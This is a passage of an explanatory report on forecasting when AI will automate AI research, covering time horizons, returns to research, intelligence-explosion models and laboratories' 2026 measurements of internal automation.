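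An appendix adds human researchers as a second input, with about two-thirds of the weight. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6x a year. If hiring continued at that pace, halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. The extra staff would matter much more if compute stopped growing altogether. They would keep software efficiency growing about 1.35x a year (the exponential of 0.95 × 0.67 × ln 1.6), and a 1,000-fold increase would take 23 years instead of never happening. But a company that stopped buying chips would probably also hire fewer people, so 1.35x may be too high.

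To test whether γ is constant, they looked at two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share nearly the same methods. They inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks and measured the Llama models directly, though less carefully than METR usually does. A single slope for both families explained 91 percent of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. This rose to 95 percent when they corrected for Meta's use of the same amount of text to train its small and large models.

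The points cover about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the curve flattens somewhat at the top. If that flattening is real, each further increase in the horizon takes a larger increase in compute. When Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve that allows for this, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. Data from only two model families aren't enough to tell whether the flattening is real.

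#### From time horizon to the event

Forecasting with time horizons still requires deciding which horizon corresponds to most research engineering. The AI Futures Project considers this a large weakness of the method, because an Automated Coder might not correspond to any finite horizon. Epoch AI adds that METR's tasks leave out much of what makes research hard, such as coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code without a clear criterion for success.

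The slope γ can be used to convert between time horizon and effective compute. Going from an eight-hour day to a working month of about 167 hours is a 21-fold increase in the horizon. With γ at 0.454, that takes 21^(1/0.454), or about 800 times as much effective compute. A 1,000x requirement therefore roughly corresponds to going from AI that can do day-long tasks to AI that can do month-long ones. If effective compute grows 12x a year, an 800-fold increase takes 2.7 years. Extending METR's trend directly gives 2.6 years.

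If the event required a week-long horizon instead of a month-long one, it would need about a twenty-third as much effective compute and would come 14 months sooner on METR's trend. Requiring 80 percent reliability instead of 50 percent would delay it. Forecasters can read the horizon's growth off a chart, but they have to study engineers' actual work to learn which length and reliability to require.

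## Forecasting when AI does part of the research

A forecaster who extends software progress at 3x a year assumes that whatever produced the 3x will keep growing as before. Until recently that was mainly a growing number of human researchers, who ran experiments on a growing stock of chips. If AI systems take over a large part of the research, research labour can grow far faster than companies can hire. The old rate is then no longer a good guide, even if it was measured accurately, and the forecaster needs to know how much software progress additional research produces.

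### Returns to research

The usual measure is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. For example, r is 1 if efficiency doubles and 2 if it quadruples.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that when software and research both grow at steady rates, r is a simple ratio:

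r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research input

Both rates are logarithmic. Research input includes researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI assistants, so the paper weights the growth of each by its share of spending. It found no public data on the assistants. For the rest, it cites staff growth of 2–3x a year at leading laboratories, growth of about 3.3x a year in the total number of chips, and an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models.

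With staff growing 2x a year, experiment compute growing 3.3x a year and salaries making up a third of spending, research input has a log growth rate of 0.693/3 + 1.194 × 2/3 = 1.03 a year, or 2.8x. Software progress of 3x a year is a log growth rate of 1.10, so r is 1.10 / 1.03 = 1.07.

The value of 1 matters because of what happens once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. In the simplest case, labour is the only research input, and doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, but twice as many researchers are working on it. It therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the next ones take:

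| Doubling of software efficiency | Months if r = 2 | Months if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 4.2 | 12 |
| Third | 3.0 | 24 |
| Fourth | 2.1 | 48 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 96 |
| Total | 17 | 186 |

If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes six months, but if r is 2, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into 20.5 months. Real progress would hit some limit first, but researchers call this accelerating path a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that the feedback could outweigh diminishing returns.

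An r below 1 doesn't rule out a large speed-up. The first doubling might take six months where human researchers would have needed a year, and the effect would fade only later. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a probability of about 60 percent that more than three years of AI progress will take less than one year.

The table also assumes that better software translates one for one into more research. Cunningham and colleagues drop that assumption, and their condition for self-sustaining acceleration has three factors:

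r × (effect of capability on research input) × (effect of software efficiency on capability) > 1

They calculate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Reported speed-ups among AI engineers suggest a gain of about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. That figure has been rising, and they don't rule out that it will soon reach 15 percent.

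### How errors in the attribution reach r

The numerator of r is an estimate of software progress, so the disagreements about that estimate carry straight over. With research input growing 2.8x a year throughout, the values are:

| Software progress per year | r |
|---|---|
| 1.57x (Patel and Han's small models) | 0.44 |
| 2x (low end of Anson Ho's range) | 0.67 |
| 3x | 1.07 |
| 10x (Ho's best guess) | 2.2 |
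| 50x (high end of Ho's range) | 3.8 |

Ho's 80 percent interval runs from a feedback loop that fades quickly to one that explodes. Ho writes in the Epoch AI newsletter that earlier estimates of r assumed progress of 3x a year, and that 10x would raise them "several-fold". In the ratio above, going from 3x to 10x only about doubles r, because the logarithm of 10 is about twice that of 3. Ho also suspects that progress was slower before the recent rise of post-training. If so, an analyst who divides the recent 10x by research growth from the 2010s will get an r that doesn't apply to any period.

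Counting hardware gains as software progress can also inflate r. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate software progress with a 700-fold fall, between 2019 and 2026, in the training time needed to match GPT-2. That is 2.5x a year and gives an r of 0.91. For nanochat's similar 600-fold fall in cost, an essay discussed earlier gives a guess that only 40x came from better learning algorithms and data. Using a 40-fold gain over the same seven years lowers r to 0.51.

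Part of the error cancels in the three-factor condition if the analyst takes all the numbers from one study. In the Rosetta Stone study, the LLaMA 3.1 slope implies software progress of 20x a year and the LLaMA 2 slope implies 4x, so r is 2.2 times as high with the LLaMA 3.1 slope. But that slope is also flatter, so each gain in efficiency adds less capability. The condition uses the product of r and the capability added per efficiency gain, which is only about 1.5 times as high.

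### Whether larger training runs inflate r

Another reason Ho thinks existing estimates of r are too high is that they credit researchers with gains that came from bigger training runs. The clearest case is the Transformer. On Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves, its advantage over an LSTM grows more than fourfold between 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP, without any further research on the Transformer.

During a software intelligence explosion, training compute would hardly grow, so gains like this would stop. Models of the explosion include research effort, and sometimes experiment compute, as sources of software progress, but Ho knows of none that includes the growth of training runs. Ho now considers an explosion less likely, though still possible, and gives about a 15 percent chance to one as extreme as five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. AI researchers might find improvements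 that work at a fixed scale, or make progress through better data, such as practice environments for reinforcement learning.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the direction of this bias but disputes its size. The size depends on how much training runs grow between when a method is discovered and when its benefit is measured. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, which leaves little time for training runs to grow.

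Davidson's invented example uses a one-year gap. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026, using new algorithms, with 3 × 10²⁵. It can calculate the gain in two ways:

1. The usual way is to ask how much compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match the 2026 model. If the answer is 10²⁶ FLOP, the gain is 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3x.
2. To hold compute fixed, the company trains a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5x.

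The two answers are close because the 2025 algorithms already include the Transformer and every other earlier innovation. Any extra benefit these innovations get from a larger run is on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out. The comparison is biased only in favor of the past year's innovations, by the extra benefit they get from a threefold increase in compute.

On a log scale, 2.5x is 76 percent of the unrounded 3.3x, so the correction cuts r by about a quarter. An r of 2 falls to 1.5, still well above the threshold of 1, but an r of 1.2 falls to 0.91. Since many published estimates lie near 1, even a small bias can determine whether an estimate is above or below the threshold.

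Davidson's reply works for a company's internal figures, if companies do measure progress this way. It doesn't apply to the public estimates, because regressions like Ho and colleagues' cover a decade in which training compute grew about a million-fold. The example's numbers are also made up. In September Davidson had considered a case in which holding training compute constant would make software progress half as fast. That would halve r, which Davidson thought could very plausibly prevent an explosion. Only companies can tell which case is closer to the truth, and Davidson asks them to publish the second calculation. Until they do, a forecaster could multiply r by 0.5 and, separately, by 0.76 to see whether the conclusion changes.

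### Whether labour can replace experiments

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so even a million AI researchers may achieve little if they must share a limited number of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can substitute for experiment compute. They collected staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

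They estimate an elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which companies raise research compute per employee when wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of compute. Labour and compute can largely replace each other if the elasticity is above 1, but a shortage of either holds back research if it is below 1.

Their first estimate of the elasticity is 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies responded by buying far more compute per employee. The second estimate measures compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it allows, which is research compute divided by the size of the largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as chips got cheaper. On this measure the elasticity is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero,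 which would make extra labour useless without extra experiments.

The choice between the two changes the r needed for an explosion. If the elasticity is above 1, an r above 1 is enough. If it is below 1, an explosion happens only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves, in which case even a fixed human staff would produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that condition implausible.

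At an elasticity of 1, labour counts in proportion to its share of spending, and r multiplied by that share must exceed 1. If salaries are a third of spending, the threshold for r is 3. With the input growth used above, r reaches 3 only if software progress is about 22x a year. A forecaster who includes experiment compute in the denominator of r and compares the result with 1 is therefore using the wrong threshold, unless labour can easily replace experiments.

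Neither estimate deserves much weight. The data cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. The first estimate is also fragile, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently.

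The answer partly depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. If a test at a thousandth of frontier scale is reliable, a company can run a thousand tests for the price of one full-sized run. Ho cites Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". This scale dependence inflates past estimates of r and makes small experiments less informative. Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials, and *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also describes experiments as the best source of new evidence.

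### Whether data would run out

If much of past software progress came from better data, r also reflects how easily companies could get that data. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson finds data shortages that would slow an explosion but none that would stop it.

A shortage of data seems the least serious problem, because software progress reduces the data needed as well as the compute, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. Improving data quality is harder, because the filters, expert demonstrations and practice tasks that companies have used all rely on existing skill. Once AI is better than the best experts, it will have to create better examples than any it has seen, probably by using a lot of compute on each one.

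The other problem is that AI may be worse at using techniques it invents than those people invented. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of posts, tutorials and code files. If AI replaces the Transformer with something better, no such material will exist at first. AI can generate training examples for the new technique, but doing so takes resources.

Davidson argues that these handicaps apply about equally at every stage, so each step takes longer but is still shorter than the one before. If every doubling in the table for r = 2 took 50 percent longer, the times would be 9, 6.4, 4.5, 3.2 and 2.3 months, and the total would rise from 17 to 25 months.

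This depends on the handicap staying constant. At r = 2, each doubling would normally take 71 percent as long as the last, so a handicap that grew by more than 41 percent per doubling would cancel the acceleration. Davidson gives reasons to expect a one-time slowdown, including that reinforcement learning already produces better-than-human data in some areas, but has no measurements of how the slowdown changes. Davidson would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion.

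A lack of suitable training data could delay the automation of AI research. There is plenty of data for learning to code, but little that shows good judgement about which experiments to run. If reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly, companies may have to build practice tasks for most parts of AI research. This should be less of a problem for research engineering than for choosing research directions, because engineering results are easier to check.

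### Kwa's eight-parameter model

AI progress can add to research by making each AI worker cheaper to run or by reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two effects separately. Thomas Kwa's forecast, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), keeps only the second, because Kwa assumes that AI does any task it can do so fast that people are always the bottleneck. The model has two equations:

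yearly change in S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = logistic(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

S is software efficiency, C is compute, L is human labour, f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do, and β sets how fast ideas get harder to find. Automating half of the tasks doubles effective labour, and automating 99 percent multiplies it by 100, because people concentrate on the tasks that remain. The exponent α reduces how much this extra labour raises research output. At an α of 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, 100 times the labour gives only 2.5 times the output.

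In the second equation, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is how fast automation spreads after that. The logistic function is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so f approaches 100 percent without reaching it.

Kwa draws each parameter from a range and runs the model many times. The median date for more than 99 percent automation is late 2032 in the note's summary and mid-2032 in its list of observations. Kwa calls the ranges "basically educated guesses" and puts little weight on the exact date.

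A simplified version of Kwa's model shows which guesses matter most. It uses the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, 37.5 percent of tasks automated in January 2026 and 1/v at 2.85, and assumes that software keeps growing at Kwa's starting rate of 5x a year and compute at 2.6x. Effective compute then has to grow about 2 million-fold for AI to do 99 percent of the tasks, which takes until September 2031. Kwa's own date is later, partly because compute growth slows after 2029.

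| Change to the simplified version | Date of 99 percent automation |
|---|---|
| None | September 2031 |
| Software progress of 2.8x a year | May 2033 |
| Software progress of 10x a year | June 2030 |
| Automation spreads at Kwa's fastest rate | End of 2028 |
| Automation spreads at Kwa's slowest rate | May 2034 |

The date shifts by three years depending on the estimate of software progress, and by more than five depending on the speed of automation, which no attribution study measures. Going from 50 to 73 percent of tasks automated takes 4.5 times as much effective compute at the fastest rate and 67 times as much at the slowest. Kwa's own sensitivity analysis likewise shows that v and β matter most.

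The percentage in the headline matters even more. On the same simplified curve, AI passes 50 percent of tasks in July 2026, 90 percent in January 2029 and 99 percent in September 2031. The 2032 date is therefore the wrong one for a reader who wants to know when AI will do most research engineering, since the model puts the halfway point about five years earlier.

Kwa chose several conservative assumptions for the model: AI never automates everything, tasks can't substitute for one another, and growth can't become faster than exponential unless the inputs also grow that fast. These assumptions rule out a software intelligence explosion, so the model can't be evidence against one. Even so, Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

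### The AI Futures Project's model

Kwa's model simplifies the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which has 33 parameters and which Kwa found hard to understand. The earlier model has three stages. The first forecasts the Automated Coder, originally by extending METR's time horizon to a length that seems sufficient, with adjustments for slower growth in compute and for help from AI. The second forecasts research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The third stage forecasts progress after that.

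| Input | Kwa | AI Futures Project | Where the values come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software progress | 5x a year in January 2026 | How research turns into software efficiency | Attribution estimates |
| Compute and staff | 2.6x and 2x a year until 2029, then slower | Projections that also slow down | Past trends, then judgement |
| Ideas getting harder to find | β from 0.3 to 1 | A similar parameter | Estimates of r and judgement |
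| Labour against experiment compute | Labour has 12–35 percent of the weight | The two partly depend on each other | Mostly judgement |
| Level of AI needed | Set by 25–50 percent automation in January 2026 | Time horizon, coding speed-up or revenue | Benchmarks, surveys and judgement |
| Research taste | Not separate | How good AI's taste is and how fast it improves | Judgement and some historical data |

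The AI Futures Project says that some of its parameter values have an empirical basis and the rest are intuitive guesses. One guess is about whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Kwa found that this parameter alone could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and so left time horizons out.

The project's earlier model, behind its "AI 2027" scenario, mistakenly assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast. This ignores diminishing returns, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Using r would have revealed the mistake. Correcting it, together with lowering estimates of how much early AI systems help, delayed the predicted date for coding automation by about two years. Other changes, such as counting experiment compute, brought the total delay to three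 to five years. With Eli Lifland's median values, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031.

The forecasts then moved earlier through 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Based on data, he now thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered the time horizon he thought the Automated Coder would require from three years to one, a judgement he made because a new Claude model had impressed him so much.

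*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a method that starts from how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that the speed-up was currently 2x, that 20x was required, and that the speed-up minus one doubles every 5 months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the speed-up would reach 20x in May 2028. After weighing all their methods, the three forecasters had medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

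The largest change came on 10 November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also give a 35–65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their methods give these dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
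|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the estimated speed-up of November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how many tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extension of self-reported labour speed-ups | Mid-2028 |

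The agreement is weaker evidence than five separate methods would normally provide, because they lean heavily on recent figures from one company, Anthropic.

### Why the dates are five years apart

The two models' forecasts looked similar at publication. One, published in December 2025, gave the end of 2031 for a superhuman coder, and the other, published in February 2026, gave 2032 for 99 percent automation. Most of the present gap between them comes from METR's October assessment of Anthropic, which reported a break in the capability trend and came out after Kwa's forecast.

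Lifland and colleagues infer from the assessment that AI has made Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI would have to speed up research labour to double overall progress. Compute growth hasn't sped up, so the whole increase has to come from software. If compute grows 4x a year and software used to grow 3x, software progress must become 3.3 times as fast. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the speed-up in labour has to be the square of that, or about 11x. If software used to grow 10x a year, software progress must become only 2.6 times as fast, and the speed-up in labour is about 7x. The required speed-up therefore depends on how past progress is divided between compute and software. Cotra's own estimate is 4–9x at the start of the acceleration and perhaps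 10x now, because the easiest ideas have already been found.

Putting the new evidence of that 10x speed-up into the simplified version of Kwa's model moves its forecast two to three and a half years earlier, without any change to the equations. In the model, a 10x speed-up of labour means that AI does 90 percent of the tasks, and reaching 99 percent takes about 900 times as much effective compute. Counting from November 2026, that takes until mid-2029 at the old pace, or until early 2028 if effective compute now grows twice as fast on a log scale. The original result was September 2031. The rest of the difference between the forecasts comes from their starting dates and from differences in structure, such as research taste and the possibility of full automation.

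That relies heavily on one estimate, AI's share of the acceleration. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, but wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3x to 3x, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. On a log scale, 80 percent of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74x, close to the forecasters' 1.7x. If AI's share of the doubling is below 50 percent, as Tadepalli calculates, its contribution is less than 1.41x. If the overall pace rose only 1.3-fold, an 80 percent share is 1.23x. Outsiders can't easily choose between these values, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

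Before the assessment, even the project's most aggressive forecast put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November 2026 below 4 percent. The February 2027 date therefore comes from the small fraction of simulations in which AI already helped that much, and in those simulations everything else tends to go quickly too. A result this surprising may mean that the model was wrong or that the 1.7x is too high. Lifland and colleagues mostly drew the first conclusion. They looked for the parameters or assumptions responsible, but called that analysis highly preliminary and couldn't settle on an explanation. When they also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2x in May, the predicted dates moved later, because AI's contribution then had to grow less steeply than in most of the simulations that matched only the November speed-up.

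## Checking forecasts against measured automation

A forecast date implies a path, so a forecaster can start checking the forecast years before that date. The worked example that gave September 2029 specifies only the endpoint. To test it, the forecaster has to add earlier points, such as the expected share of research engineering done by AI at the end of 2026 and 2027, and compare them with measurements that define automation in the same way. The leading laboratories began publishing some such measurements in 2026.

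### What the laboratories measured

The event in that example was AI completing tasks that took up more than half of research engineers' hours in 2025, with people only setting the tasks, supervising and approving the results. The closest match is an index that Anthropic published in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude, Anthropic's model, then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate instance of Claude rated AI's role in it on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5.

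In August, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work (level 4), up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at or above level 3, in which AI does large chunks under close direction, and none was at level 5, which is full autonomy. So AI already does most of the work if level 3 counts, but not if the standard is level 4.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed unaided 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

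These figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that those choices may have changed. Such a change could raise the average success rate even if the agents didn't improve. Suppose researchers delegate only two kinds of task, run monitoring and serving code, with success rates fixed at 79 and 25 percent. If monitoring grows from 20 to 60 percent of the delegated tasks, average success rises from 36 to 57 percent.

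At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code by October 2026, but Decrypt reported that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. A company can therefore truthfully announce that AI writes most of its code even when people take part in most of the changes.

| Company | Share | Share of what | What people may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August | 26% | All AI research and development, weighted by human working time | Supervise, correct and approve |
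| OpenAI, October | 46% | Two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers delegated | Set the task |
| Google DeepMind, October | About 12% | Code changes | Anything short of steering or contributing |

The companies can't be ranked by these figures, because each is a share of something different. OpenAI's standard is also stricter than level 4, which allows a person to correct the AI along the way. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. The same report announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. These statements can both be true, because the goal allows for human help.

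### What this does to the 2029 date

If Anthropic's index keeps rising by 25 points every six months, Claude will lead half of the work by about February 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same two data points would pass half in October 2026. Both dates are more than two years before September 2029.

The forecast may have assumed too large a requirement, or Anthropic's staff may have spent those six months learning to hand over work that the models could already do. Thomas Kwa's model, which treats automation as an S-shaped function of effective compute, gives a rough check. At Kwa's starting rates, effective compute grows about 3.6 times in six months. If that growth alone took the share from 1 to 26 percent, going from 50 to 73 percent would need only 1.4 times as much effective compute, whereas Kwa's fastest assumption was 4.5 times. Either Kwa's range had automation rising much too slowly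 with effective compute, or adoption accounted for a good part of the increase.

Adoption grew quickly at OpenAI. In mid-August its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. By October the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Growth from adoption can't continue once staff have delegated everything the models can do, so extending this trend in a straight line is a poor way to forecast 2027.

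The forecaster should still change the forecast. The earlier example gave probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 percent to requirements of 10x, 1,000x and 1,000,000x today's effective compute. Suppose the forecaster judges that a figure like Anthropic's 26 percent had a 60 percent chance of appearing by now if the requirement is 10x, 20 percent if it is 1,000x and 2 percent if it is 1,000,000x. By Bayes' rule, the three probabilities become 59, 39 and 2 percent, and the chance that the event comes within two years rises from 38 to 69 percent. The estimates of software progress stay the same throughout, so even a weak direct measurement can change the forecast date more than another attribution study would.

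Forecasts based on METR's time horizon need a different correction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours on METR's benchmark tasks. Months later, OpenAI's agents finished just under half of real tasks lasting two to four hours. Sixteen hours is about five times the midpoint of that range, or 2.4 doublings, which takes 10 to 17 months if the horizon doubles every four to seven months. The comparison is crude, since the models come from different companies and researchers' descriptions of real tasks may be less clear than those in a benchmark. But it suggests that a date based on the benchmark alone may be a year or so too early for unaided work.

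The pace of improvement looks more like the benchmark's. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks than its March agents had on two-to-four-hour tasks. So the length of task the agents could complete at a fixed success rate more than doubled in seven months, unless the difference comes from a change in what researchers delegated.

### Speed, value and research progress

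METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3x as fast with AI. Median answers to three questions about the value of respondents' work ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

AI can increase the speed of work more than its value because it changes which tasks people do. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but isn't important to the project. Suppose such a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on core work, which AI makes 1.5x as fast, and 20 hours on dashboards, which it makes 4.5x as fast. Without AI, the same output would have taken 30 + 90 = 120 hours, so the speed gain is 3x. If an unassisted hour of dashboard work is worth a third as much as an unassisted hour of core work,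 the week's output is worth 30 + 30 = 60 unassisted hours of core work, a value gain of 1.5x over a 40-hour week.

The gain is even smaller for a whole research project, which includes not just engineering but also choosing experiments, interpreting results and waiting for training runs. If engineering takes half of the project's time and becomes ten times faster, while the rest takes as long as before, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55 of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.8x. Even if engineering took no time at all, the speed-up would be only 2x.

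Some measurements cover part of that other half. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone down an unhelpful path, and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate Claude preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model to the researchers' choices 51 percent of the time, and those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64 percent of the time. Anthropic picked moments when the human choice could be improved on, so the models aren't necessarily better than researchers overall. At OpenAI, interviewees still criticised the agents' research judgement in November, though they credited Codex, the company's coding agent, with helping to produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

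#### Is the tenfold speed-up plausible?

These figures are relevant to the labour speed-up of about 10x that Cotra inferred from Anthropic's overall progress. Cotra notes that this estimate fits informal reports of about 12x from Anthropic staff, and explains that a 10x speed-up means every researcher does ten days of work in one day, which is much more than having nine assistants.

The index suggests a smaller speedup. Suppose AI makes the 26 percent of work that it leads ten times faster and the 64 percent on which it collaborates three times faster, with no change to the remaining 10 percent. Research labour then speeds up 2.9x. Under Cotra's assumption that labour and experiment compute matter equally, software progress speeds up by the square root of 2.9, or 1.7x. If compute grows 4x a year and software used to improve 3x a year, overall progress is 1.3 times as fast as before.

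That is at the low end of the range METR would find unsurprising for Anthropic, and well below its main estimate of 1.9x. But according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate falls to 1.4x when METR includes models from all developers. The speed-ups in this calculation are guesses, and the weights may be too. If the index weights work by the hours people spend on it now, work that AI has already taken over counts for little, and the true gain is larger.

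OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount, or 30 percent of its compute. If a team's output is proportional to its headcount, 60 people with agents produce as much as 100 without them, a gain of 1.7x per person. Someone who believed in a tenfold gain should have been willing to give up nearly 90 percent. The question was hypothetical and the people work at a different company, so the survey can't refute Cotra's figure, but the large gap is a reason to doubt it.

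#### How far to trust self-reports

METR has good reason to doubt the gains people reported in its survey. In its early 2025 experiment, people overestimated AI's effect on how long their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. METR's staff, who know that result, reported lower value gains than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who claimed gains of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It could examine the public output of two of them and is confident that both exaggerated. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, so AI enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

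Laboratories' internal surveys have similar problems. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that they produced about 4x as much with Mythos Preview as they would with no AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had objected to an earlier Anthropic survey because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Counts of code are a worse measure. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Redwood Research has guessed that even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, engineers' productivity would less than double, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code of very little value.

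### Proposals for better tracking

Epoch AI has come closest to providing a common standard. OpenAI used Epoch AI's task list, while Anthropic drew up its own list but rated the tasks on Epoch AI's scale. Epoch AI groups its tasks into six stages: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. It split any task whose parts AI might automate at very different times, and separated out decisions that need taste, such as whether to scale up a training recipe. Epoch AI warns that the list describes how people do AI research, so it could miss progress by AI systems that work very differently.

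OpenAI sorted its agents' output tokens into these stages. High-level planning still accounted for a very small fraction of the tokens in August. Token counts are a poor measure of importance, though, because deciding to abandon a research direction may take one paragraph, while monitoring a training run takes thousands of log entries.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, some of which deal with oversight rather than the extent of automation. They recommend combining several, since each can change for reasons unrelated to automation. These seem the most useful for checking a date:

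| Metric | Expected change as AI takes over research engineering | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI alone, people alone and both together | People add less and less to what AI achieves alone | Test tasks are tidier than real ones |
| How the company divides its compute | A larger share goes to running AI for its own staff | Models write longer answers |
| Number of researchers | Falls, or grows more slowly than research output | Hiring becomes harder |
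| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Falls faster than before | Developers train for the test |

Attribution studies try to estimate the quantity in the last row. If that quantity starts to fall faster, the other rows show whether AI is a likely cause.

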